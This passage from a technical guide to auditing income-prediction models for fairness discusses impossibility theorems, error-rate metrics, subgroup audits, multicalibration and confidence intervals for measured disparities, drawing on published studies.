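Changing the data to equalize base rates does not ensure fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data in this way. There then appeared to be parity on the usual metrics, but the team still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

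### Why calibrated scores conflict with balanced scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about scores, which involves calibration within groups and two balance conditions. Applied to income, one balance condition requires high earners to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for low earners.

Call these two averages *h* and *l*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so in each group:

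*b* = *b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *l*

Rearranging gives:

*b* / (1 − *b*) = *l* / (1 − *h*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless *h* = 1 and *l* = 0. In that case, the fraction is undefined and the model predicts perfectly. If high earners of both sexes in the example have an average score of 0.60, calibration requires an average score of 0.17 for low-earning men and 0.05 for low-earning women.

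This theorem is about average scores, so it does not rule out equal error rates in the final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the condition under which a set of decisions could come from calibrated scores with a single threshold *t*. In every group, precision must be at least *t*, and the share of low-income predictions that are correct must exceed 1 − *t*.

In the example, 84% of the low predictions for men and 95% of those for women are right. The model could score each man either 0.76 or 0.16 and each woman either 0.48 or 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it would predict a low income for every woman, because the women's precision is only 48%, but a threshold of 0.4 works. The scores are calibrated, and the decisions at 0.4 satisfy equalised odds. The balance conditions still fail, as the theorem requires, because the average score of high earners is 0.52 for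 men and 0.31 for women.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated model can equalise either false positives or false negatives in its scores across groups, but not both. Even equalising one is unattractive, because no method does better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

### Approximate fairness

Auditors rarely need exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions nearly hold, either the groups have nearly equal base rates or the model is nearly perfect. The smaller the permitted margin, the closer the case must be to one of these exceptions.

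Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that allowing a margin of a few percentage points lets many models have similar false negative rates, false positive rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

Such margins can make it possible to satisfy all three measures, but they can also allow a large disparity. In the example, suppose the men's results stay the same, and a better model for women has a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 3%. Precision for women is then 72%, so all three measures are within five points of the men's. However, low-earning men are now nearly three times as likely as low-earning women to receive a high prediction, because five points is a large margin relative to the men's FPR of 8%. The identity also doesn't show whether such a model is achievable, and simply raising the women's decision threshold would tend to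 lower their TPR along with their FPR.

Adding demographic parity makes the task harder. If equalised odds holds exactly and the base rates differ by 19 points, keeping the demographic parity gap to five points or less requires a TPR no more than 26 points above the FPR. The difference in the example is 52 points, so the model would have to become much less useful. Allowing small violations of equalised odds loosens this limit somewhat. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision together. They report improvements on all three with little loss of performance.

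*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Auditors should therefore choose metrics by starting from the harm they want to detect.

### Which mistakes cause harm

When a high predicted income gets someone a loan, the obvious harm comes from false negatives, and equal opportunity compares their rate across groups. In the example, 120 high-earning men and 44 high-earning women are denied loans, which is 40% of the high earners of each sex.

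When a high predicted income ends someone's benefit, false positives cause the harm. Here, 56 low-earning men and 71 low-earning women wrongly lose support. It is therefore natural to compare false positive rates (FPRs), and multiplying the difference by the value of the benefit gives the difference in average loss. If the benefit is worth $500 a month and the FPR is 8% for women and 3% for men, low-earning women lose $25 a month more on average than low-earning men. Chouldechova derived the same relationship for a simple sentencing policy, in which the average extra punishment is the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in FPR.

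*Aequitas* recommends comparing two error rates across groups, and which two depends on how the model is used. If the model decides who gets help, such as a loan, they are the false negative rate and the share of rejected people who should have been accepted. If it decides who is penalised, they are the false positive rate and the share of penalised people who did not deserve it (1 − precision).

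The two comparisons for penalties can give different results. In the benefit example, low earners of both sexes have the same 8% risk of wrongly losing support, but 52% of the women who lose it are low earners, compared with 24% of the men. The first figure is more useful to a claimant who wants to know her risk in advance, and the second to an official planning for appeals.

Mistakes that appear to favour people can still harm them. For example, a borrower who receives an unaffordable loan may face penalty fees and find it harder to borrow again. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, designed a decision tree, the "Fairness Compass", to help developers choose a metric and record their reasons. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) applied the tree to loan approvals and arrived at demographic parity, but argued that this choice could cause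 long-term harm. A different path through the tree leads to equal false positive rates, which here means that people who would default are equally likely to get a loan in each group. The quality of the choice therefore depends on how accurately the tree's users answer its questions about consequences.

### The case against equalising error rates

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a longer version of the 2018 paper, argue that enforcing common fairness metrics can harm the very groups that the metrics should protect. They start from the costs and benefits of each decision. Suppose a lender gains $1,000 if a borrower repays and loses $3,000 if not. Lending is worthwhile when the probability of repayment *r* satisfies:

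*r* × 1,000 ≥ (1 − *r*) × 3,000

This holds when *r* is at least 75%. The lender should apply that threshold to everyone, regardless of group.

A single threshold usually produces unequal error rates because the groups have different distributions of risk. In a US health survey, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found diabetes in 11% of Asian adults and 9% of white adults. Screening everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian and 69% of white people. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without diabetes who would be screened, would be 79% for Asian people and 67% for white people.

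To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the risk threshold to 2.2% for Asian people and lower it to 1% for white people. Some Asian people at relatively high risk would miss a useful test, and some white people at low risk would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all possible risk distributions, no policy that maximises the benefits satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

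The underlying problem is called inframarginality. Whether a rule treats people alike depends on what happens at the threshold, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. Suppose an auditor adds 500 women without jobs to the income example, and the model correctly predicts low income for all of them. The women's FPR falls from 8% to 5.1%, even though the predictions for the women already in the sample don't change.

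Making predictions worse can equalise false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to predict violent reoffending, then made the scores of Black defendants progressively less informative by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57, down from 0.76.

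### Replies in defence of error rates

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly because it gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the requirement shifts the burden of that uncertainty to the decision-maker. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal false positive rates do not necessarily mean the model has worse information about one group. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, but the original AUC was also slightly higher for Black defendants.

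The law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* offers a different defence. It argues that equal precision or calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given prediction, while fairness usually concerns how to treat that person. The article proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness. In the income example, this ratio is 0.47 for men and 1.6 for women, even though equalised odds holds. The ratio also depends on base rates, so the inframarginality objection still applies.

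The argument for a single threshold also depends on whose benefits count. Patients gain from accurate screening, but a bank's most profitable lending threshold may not be best for applicants. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare.

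Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is not always right. The consequences of a mistake can differ between people, a lender may not have enough money for every qualified applicant, and loans can affect whole communities. Biased labels can also distort the risk estimates. When people disagree about how to balance competing goals, the 2023 paper proves that policies satisfying several causal fairness criteria are usually worse on every goal than some alternative. That result does not extend to demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

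The case against forcing error rates to be equal is strong when the risk estimates are accurate and the people affected benefit from accurate decisions, but the case against measuring error rates is weaker. A lender that gives every woman a score of 0.11, the base rate for women, would pass a calibration test, but comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem. Unequal error rates are best treated as a reason to check the labels, features and threshold before attributing the difference to base rates.

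### Matching the metric to the use

| Use of the income model | Main harm to the person | Metric to start with | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | A high earner is refused | Equal opportunity | FPR, because an unaffordable loan also causes harm |
| Ending a benefit | A low earner loses support | Equal false positive rates | Precision, to see how many terminations are wrong |
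| Choosing who sees adverts for well-paid jobs | A group sees fewer opportunities | Demographic parity gap and disparate impact ratio | Whether the people selected are interested and qualified |
| Selecting people for a manual income check | A low earner faces a needless investigation | Equal precision | FPR, to compare the risk for all low earners |
| Giving scores to a caseworker | The same score means different things for different groups | Calibration within groups | TPR, because crude scores can be calibrated |
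| Decisions whose true outcomes nobody observes | Wrong decisions stay hidden | Demographic parity gap | Causal tests such as counterfactual fairness, if the diagram is credible |
| Comparing models in research, with no decision attached | None directly | All the rates for every group | Base rates and the income cut-off |

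## Measuring and explaining errors by subgroup

Once an auditor has chosen a metric, computing it for each group takes little more than counting. Explaining a difference between groups is harder because it can have several causes, each of which calls for a different response. A model may miss a larger share of high earners in one group because fewer people in that group earn that much, because the features describe their work less well, because the training data contain too few people from that group, or because the model is too simple.

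### Building the table of errors

The auditor runs the trained model on the test rows and records each person's prediction, true label and group. The auditor then calculates each group's false positive rate and its false negative rate, which is the share of high earners that the model misses. The results should also include the counts behind each rate, because a rate based on 40 people is much less reliable than one based on 4,000.

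Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a random forest on UCI Adult. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. The team used 32,561 rows, left sex out of the inputs and kept 20% of the rows for testing. The two error rates below are theirs, the base rates are approximate, and the last three rows follow by arithmetic:

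| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 11% |
| High earners predicted low | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Low earners predicted high | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Everyone predicted high | 26% | 9% |
| Share of high predictions that are right | 70% | 67% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 19% | 8% |

The bottom row is the least useful because the model is right about most women by predicting a low income. If a high prediction gets someone a loan, both kinds of mistake favour men. The model misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and low-earning men are more than three times as likely as low-earning women to get a high prediction. A lender who checked only precision would see no problem, because it is nearly equal for men and women.

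The gap among high earners is less certain than the gap among low earners. The test data contain only about 240 high-earning women, so their 44.8% has a margin of error of 6.4 points either way, and that range overlaps with the men's. Among low earners, the two false positive rates are much too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation.

### Thirty times more data and a wider gap

If a model makes more mistakes about a small group, the obvious remedy is more data. Ding and colleagues compared boosted trees trained on their reconstruction of UCI Adult with boosted trees trained on ACSIncome, which has over thirty times as many rows:

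| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| White high earners identified | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Black high earners identified | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The newer model identifies more high earners in both groups, but the improvement is larger for White people. Black high earners were 1.27 times as likely as White high earners to get a wrong prediction in 1994, and 1.44 times as likely in 2018.

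This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the year, survey, sample, real value of the income cut-off, race codes and some of the features also differ. The 1994 figure for Black people is also imprecise. If Ding's team split the data as in its income cut-off experiments, the test set had only about 160 Black high earners, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The comparison therefore can't establish that the gap grew, let alone why, but it does show that a very large dataset doesn't guarantee a small gap.

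Collecting more data has reduced subgroup errors in other fields. Ding and colleagues give the example of IBM, which collected a more diverse set of photographs after researchers found that commercial facial recognition had high error rates for dark-skinned women. IBM then reported a tenfold drop in error for that group. But a photograph usually contains enough information for a correct prediction, while ten census features are often not enough to determine a person's income.

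An invented example shows how this uncertainty produces a gap. Suppose the features divide people into two types. In both groups, 70% of type A and 30% of type B are high earners. Type A makes up 60% of the first group but only 30% of the second. With unlimited data, the most accurate model predicts high income for type A and low income for type B:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 54% | 42% |
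| True positive rate | 78% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 16% |

This model uses the exact probabilities and makes the same prediction for people with the same features, yet it misses half of the high earners in the second group and only 22% in the first. More rows would not change these error rates, because the probabilities are already exact for these features.

Features can also be less informative for one group. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are high earners. The features split the first group into one half with a 90% chance of high income and another with a 10% chance. In the second group, the chances are 60% and 40%. The best model then has a true positive rate of 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, even though the base rates are equal.

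### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample, and comparing the predictions for people with one combination of features:

- Noise is the irreducible error, meaning the share of these people whose label differs from the best possible prediction.
- Bias is 1 if the majority of the models disagree with the best possible prediction, and 0 otherwise.
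- Variance is the share of models that disagree with the majority.

"Bias" is a statistical term here and does not mean discrimination. If 70% of the people with these features are high earners and eight models in ten predict high income, then noise is 30%, bias is 0 and variance is 20%. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. This is less than the 50% sum of noise and variance because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. The formula therefore gives noise a lower weight, so it contributes 18 points instead of 30.

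Let *N*, *B* and *V* be the contributions of noise, bias and variance, averaged over a group. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then:

gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

The same split works for false positive and false negative rates. If noise differs between the groups, a model can close the gap only by using additional information or by departing from the best possible predictions. The team therefore recommends finding the cause of a gap before forcing the error rates to be equal:

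| Cause | Part of the error | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | Noise | The gap stays as the training data grow | Decide whether the gap is acceptable for this use; more rows will not help |
| Less informative features for one group | Noise | The gap is concentrated in certain occupations or other clusters | Collect more detailed variables |
| Too few examples | Variance | Predictions change when the model is retrained on another sample | Collect more rows, especially from the affected group |
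| A model that is too simple | Bias | A more flexible model has a smaller gap on the same data | Change the type of model |

To test the effect of sample size, Chen's team trained random forests on random subsets of UCI Adult, which keeps the year, survey and features the same. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The team then fitted a curve to each error rate:

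error = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of training rows, *α* and *β* describe how fast the error falls, and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves imply that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain even then. The table above shows gaps of 6 and 7.8 points, so more rows might narrow the first a little but would not narrow the second. The team warns that *δ* is hard to estimate, but the result fits with Ding's. Extra rows help a model trained on 1,000 people far more than one trained on a million.

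Noise is harder to measure than variance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly, because both depend on the best possible model, which nobody has. Chen's team tried three ways of approximating noise on UCI Adult. One put the unavoidable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, while another put it at no more than 4% for men and 2.7% for women. By these methods, men's incomes are harder to predict, but the estimates of how hard vary widely. The estimates also combine all types of mistakes, so they cannot explain why the model misses more high-earning women.

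The gap between men and women was much wider among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, than in other occupations. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help. An auditor could test this with ACSIncome, which has hundreds of occupation codes, although it still lacks a column for seniority. Training separate models for men and women raised error rates for both groups, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

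### Why parity by sex and by race is not enough

A table with one row for each sex and one for each race can hide a large gap for people who belong to two of those groups. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 high earners:

| | High earners | Identified | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 348 | 58% |
| White women | 300 | 192 | 64% |
| Black men | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Black women | 40 | 12 | 30% |

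A model can have a true positive rate of exactly 60% for men, women, White people and Black people, yet miss 70% of high-earning Black women. An audit that checked sex and race separately would find no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, in which a model selects all Black men and White women and nobody else.

The simplest solution is to add a row for every combination, but two sexes, nine race codes and five age bands already give 90 combinations, many with hardly any high earners. Ferrara warns that audits of such small groups often produce false alarms, while fixed limits can miss real gaps in large groups.

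An auditor also cannot demand equal error rates for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. They proved that even then, finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method is certain to succeed. In practice, auditors can search for it with ordinary learning methods.

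### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The method treats fairness as a game between two programs, a Learner that trains models and an Auditor that looks for unfair treatment:

1. The Learner trains a model for accuracy alone.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. It gives each protected attribute a weight, adds up the weights for each person, and places everyone above a certain total in the subgroup.
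3. The Learner trains another model, with a penalty for unfairness to every subgroup found so far.
4. The Auditor examines the mixture of all the models up to that point, and the two programs repeat steps 3 and 4.

The result is a mixture that picks one of its models at random for each prediction. For false positives, the Auditor measures the violation as:

violation = (low earners in the subgroup as a share of everyone) × |subgroup's FPR − overall FPR|

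The first factor stops tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also gives them little protection. A 50-point difference for a subgroup whose low earners are 1% of the population counts the same as a 5-point difference for a subgroup whose low earners are 10%.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same team tested the method on four datasets. The UCI Adult test used 2,021 rows, about half of them high earners, with age, race and sex as protected attributes. Models constrained only on single attributes were considerably less fair to subgroups than the models the search produced. The search had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, but it produced a useful range of compromises between accuracy and fairness. The team measured all results on the training data, so the results may be worse for new people.

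The clearest figures come from a dataset on violent crime in US communities, where the method cut the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. To check whether the Auditor was missing worse subgroups, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes to two and tested 400 subgroups exhaustively. After about 1,300 rounds, the violation was below 0.0028 in every subgroup. On data about law students, constraining only single attributes was almost enough, so hidden subgroup gaps are common but do not always occur.

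### Repairing scores with multicalibration

Multicalibration applies the idea behind subgroup search to scores rather than decisions, by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and proved that it can be achieved for any collection of sufficiently large groups.

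The original method repairs an existing model in rounds. Suppose 200 people have a score of 0.6 and 120 of them are high earners, so the score is right overall. Among them are 50 Black women, of whom only 20 are high earners:

1. The algorithm compares the score with the actual share of high earners in each group. For the Black women, the share is 40%.
2. It lowers their scores from 0.6 to 0.4.
3. It checks again. The other 150 people still have a score of 0.6, but 100 of them are high earners, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.67.
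4. It continues until no group's score is off by more than a chosen margin.

The process ends because each correction reduces the average squared difference between scores and labels, which cannot fall below zero. The algorithm needs fresh data for these checks, and it has to round the scores so that enough people share each value. If the rounding is too fine, it starts correcting random variation.

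Multicalibration makes later corrections easier, although it does not equalise error rates, because groups with different base rates still have different score distributions. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) showed that a suitably multicalibrated score needs only one adjustment per group to bring false positive rates close together, even when the groups overlap. Ten groups then need ten adjustments, rather than one for each of up to 1,024 combinations of groups. The paper's preliminary tests on Pennsylvania census data supported the theory.

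### Whether the repair is worthwhile

Ordinary training may already produce well-calibrated scores. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tabular, image and text data. The groups for ACSIncome included multiracial people, American Indians, seniors and Black women. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration did not reduce the calibration error in the worst group. Older methods that adjust all scores with a single curve sometimes did almost as well as multicalibration, with far less computation.

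*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports similar results for a neural network on ACSIncome, which had an average calibration error of 3.1 percentage points overall and 8.2 in what appears to be the worst group. Multicalibration reduced these errors to 2.7 and 7.6. Platt scaling, which fits a single logistic curve to all the scores, reduced them to 1.6 and 7.1. An auditor who looked only at the network's overall calibration, which was reasonable, would have missed most of the worst group's error.

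*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains with a method that doesn't require anyone to name the groups. It fits boosted trees to the labels, with the current score as an extra input. A tree can then, for example, pick out women with scores above 0.6 and correct their scores. The corrected score becomes an input to the next round, and the process stops when predictions for held-out data no longer improve, which took 35 rounds on ACSIncome.

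Across 11 datasets, seven of them from the ACS, this method reduced multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. The gap was smaller on a short list of groups chosen in advance, where the reductions were 54% and 36%. However, the starting model was a logistic regression, so some of the improvement may come from adding boosted trees to a model that was too simple. The method also improved models at Meta that already used boosted trees and Platt scaling in 24 of 27 live comparisons, but these tests measured predictive performance, not fairness to particular groups.

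Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, proved that this style of training can protect every group in a chosen collection with a single rounding step at the end, if the trees are flexible enough. But more flexible trees need more data, so avoiding rounding in every round replaces one drawback with another. An auditor of a census model should therefore first measure calibration in each group, then try a simple recalibration before giving up training data for a more complex repair.

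### A model pretrained on synthetic tables

Like the pretrained networks that Kenfack and colleagues studied, TabPFN can label census rows after seeing some examples. Its developers pretrain it on millions of artificial tables generated from random causal diagrams with equations attached. Because it sees so little real data, one might hope that it would pick up fewer of society's biases.

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this on UCI Adult and three other datasets. In one experiment with 500 training rows from UCI Adult, TabPFN had a smaller demographic parity gap than the older models. Another experiment, also with 500 rows, did not show this advantage. In that experiment the team also simulated biased data collection by removing 70% of a subgroup of women with long working hours. In the table, the figure after each arrow is for the biased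 sample, and the one before it is for an unbiased sample of the same size. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over race and sex:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 86% → 81% | 16 → 23 | 29 → 34 |
| Random forest | 86% → 81% | 12 → 16 | 29 → 33 |
| Simple neural network | 88% → 82% | 16 → 25 | 25 → 32 |
| Logistic regression | 83% → 81% | 13 → 21 | 25 → 37 |

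TabPFN was neither the most accurate nor the fairest model in the study, and the biased sample widened its gaps, as it did for the other models. This is unsurprising because TabPFN still learns how income relates to the features from the labelled census rows. Liu and colleagues conclude that its fairness gains are moderate and inconsistent. Averaging over race and sex hides which groups do worst, and the study did not measure calibration by group.

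### Language models as income predictors

A language model can predict income without any labelled census rows. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces folktexts, a package that turns each ACS record into a short description of a person and prompts the model to answer whether that person earned more than $50,000. The package computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to the two possible answers, averaging over both answer orders because models tend to give more probability to one position. It can also prompt the model to state the probability as a number.

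The team tested 17 models on 160,000 people from the 2018 survey. The best models ranked people by income better than logistic regression (AUC of 0.86 against 0.79) but not as well as boosted trees (0.90). Their scores were poor estimates of probability. With the two-answer question, the average calibration error ranged from 14 to 63 percentage points, compared with 3 for logistic regression and less than 1 for boosted trees. Asking for a number instead often reduced the error, which fell from 24 points to 5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

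Cruz and colleagues also compared calibration for the three largest racial groups. The two worst models were versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B with extra training to follow instructions. They scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true chance of high income. If Mixtral gave an Asian person with a 60% chance a score of 0.60, it would give a Black person with the same chance about 0.43, which is below a decision threshold of 0.5. Most other models had no gap this striking, and some versions without the extra training erred in the opposite direction.

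These models are now old, so the figures should not replace an audit of a current one. The direction of the error also varied between models, so a correction designed for one could make another worse. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the Mixtral model was right 76% of the time on the two-answer question, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

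## Separating real disparities from chance and from analysts' choices

A measured gap between groups depends partly on which people happen to be in the training and test data and partly on the analyst's decisions. Two competent auditors can therefore get noticeably different gaps from the same survey file.

### Sampling error in a gap

Suppose the test data contain 60 high earners from a small group and 3,000 from a large one. The model identifies 30 of the 60 (50%) and 1,800 of the 3,000 (60%), which is a gap of ten percentage points in true positive rates. The standard error measures how much such a gap typically varies from one random sample to another:

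standard error = √[TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / *n*₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂) / *n*₂]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of high earners in the test data, not the sizes of the whole groups. In the example:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 3,000) = √(0.00417 + 0.00008) = 0.065

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If an auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The interval here runs from −3 to 23 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a very large one.

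Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 high earners in the small group. Increasing the number in the larger group from 3,000 to three million would only reduce the margin of error from 12.8 points to 12.7, whereas having 600 in the small group would reduce it to 4.4. To reduce the margin to five points, the auditor would need about 440 high earners in the small group, far more than the number of Black high earners in a typical UCI Adult test set.

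An interval that includes zero does not show that the model treats the groups equally. If the true gap in the example were ten points, an audit of this size would fail to find a statistically significant gap about two-thirds of the time.

False alarms are also common, especially when the auditor subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. If five groups each have 60 high earners and the same underlying true positive rate of 60%, their highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 15 points on average, by chance alone.

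### Intervals for the disparate impact ratio

A ratio needs a different formula. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near its estimated value, because the uncertainty of a straight line is easy to calculate. If a share *a* of *n*₁ women and a share *b* of *n*₂ men are high earners, the result is:

standard error ≈ (*a* / *b*) × √[(1 − *a*) / (*n*₁ × *a*) + (1 − *b*) / (*n*₂ × *b*)]

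Besse and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in matrix form. For the 16,192 women and 32,650 men in UCI Adult, the standard error is 0.0086, which reproduces their interval of 0.34 to 0.38. For ethnic origin, which they reduced to Caucasian and non-Caucasian, the ratio is 0.60, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.64. Both intervals are far below 0.8, so chance does not plausibly explain either disparity.

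Those figures describe incomes in the survey, but the method works equally well for a model's predictions or for a ratio of true positive rates. In the example with 60 high earners, that ratio is 0.83, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.05.

Besse's team also examined the German Credit data and found a disparate impact ratio of 0.77 by origin, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. The team concluded that the data do not prove a breach of the 80% rule, but they do not prove compliance either, so the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. The team's formal test assumes that the ratio is at or below 0.8 unless the data rule this out, and the German data do not.

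The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test rows, putting each row back after drawing it. Some people then appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the gap or ratio.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Besse and colleagues compared the two methods on the ratio for sex. The formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and the bootstrap gave 0.349 to 0.385. They recommend the formula because it is much faster. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a convenient formula, such as the difference between the highest and lowest of nine groups.

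However, the bootstrap cannot compensate for a small sample. If a group has three high earners and the model identifies all of them, every resample that includes any of them will show a true positive rate of 100%. The interval then has zero width, even though three people are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

### When retraining changes a person's prediction

These intervals treat the trained model as fixed, but retraining it on another random sample of people would flip some predictions. This variation is the variance term in Chen and colleagues' breakdown of error.

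A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for every person in the test data. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree. If *B*₁ of the *B* models predict high income and *B*₀ predict low income, then:

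self-consistency = 1 − 2 × *B*₀ × *B*₁ / [*B* × (*B* − 1)]

Suppose 60 of the 101 models predict high income for someone and 41 predict low income. The models form 5,050 pairs, of which 60 × 41 = 2,460 disagree. Self-consistency is therefore 1 − 2,460 / 5,050 = 0.51, close to the minimum of about 0.5. This person's prediction depends almost entirely on which people the developer happened to train on. If all 101 models agreed, self-consistency would be 1.

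The measure does not use the person's true income, so models can agree perfectly about someone and all be wrong.

Cooper's team then built a system that predicts by majority vote of the 101 models if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of them to agree, and otherwise abstains. The team expected people or some other process to handle the remaining cases. It ran the experiment on 30,162 complete rows of UCI Adult, with ten different splits into training and test data, and on the 195,665 Californian rows of ACSIncome, with five splits. All the models used a decision threshold of 0.5.

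The system's abstention rate depended heavily on the type of model. With logistic regression, it abstained for 2% of women and 4% of men in UCI Adult, and for about 1% of each sex in the larger California dataset. With single decision trees, it abstained for 18% of women and 38% of men in UCI Adult, and for about half of each sex in California, so a larger dataset did not guarantee stable predictions.

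Logistic regression was also more accurate than a single tree in both datasets. An auditor who finds very unstable predictions should therefore ask whether the developer could use a steadier model. But even if one type of model gives stable predictions, another type may give different ones.

### Who gets no prediction

The results for random forests show how abstention affects the groups. Cooper and colleagues report false negatives as a share of everyone in a group, since their false positive and false negative figures add up to the group's total error. On that basis, the forests miss fewer women (5.3%) than men (11.6%) in UCI Adult. This is mainly because far fewer women are high earners. Dividing by the number of high earners gives the usual true positive rates and reverses the comparison:

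| | TPR of a single forest | No prediction | TPR among people who get a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, women | 54% | 11% | 54% |
| UCI Adult, men | 63% | 28% | 71% |
| California, non-White people | 70% | 32% | 82% |
| California, White people | 74% | 35% | 87% |

In UCI Adult, abstention widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from about 10 points to 17, but narrowed the gap in false positive rates from about 10 points to 4. In California, the gap in true positive rates between White and non-White people grew slightly.

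The system abstains for more men than women overall because most women in UCI Adult are clear cases of low income. Among high earners, however, the published figures imply that it abstains for about 41% of both sexes. Only about 32% of all high-earning women and 42% of all high-earning men get a correct automatic prediction. If a bank used this system to approve loans, the fairness of the process would depend largely on how its staff handled the cases where the system abstained.

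Abstaining avoids many mistakes. In UCI Adult, the error rate was close to 40% among the people for whom the system abstained and 8% among the rest, compared with 17% for a single forest. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was itself a majority vote of 51 models. This version abstained for only 2% of women and 5% of men, but its error rate was 14%, and the gap in true positive rates was again about 10 points.

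### Are most benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues concluded that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once an analyst accounts for unstable predictions, even without a fairness correction. They named UCI Adult as one of two exceptions. They also tested COMPAS, two credit datasets, three Californian census tasks, and mortgage applications in New York and Texas.

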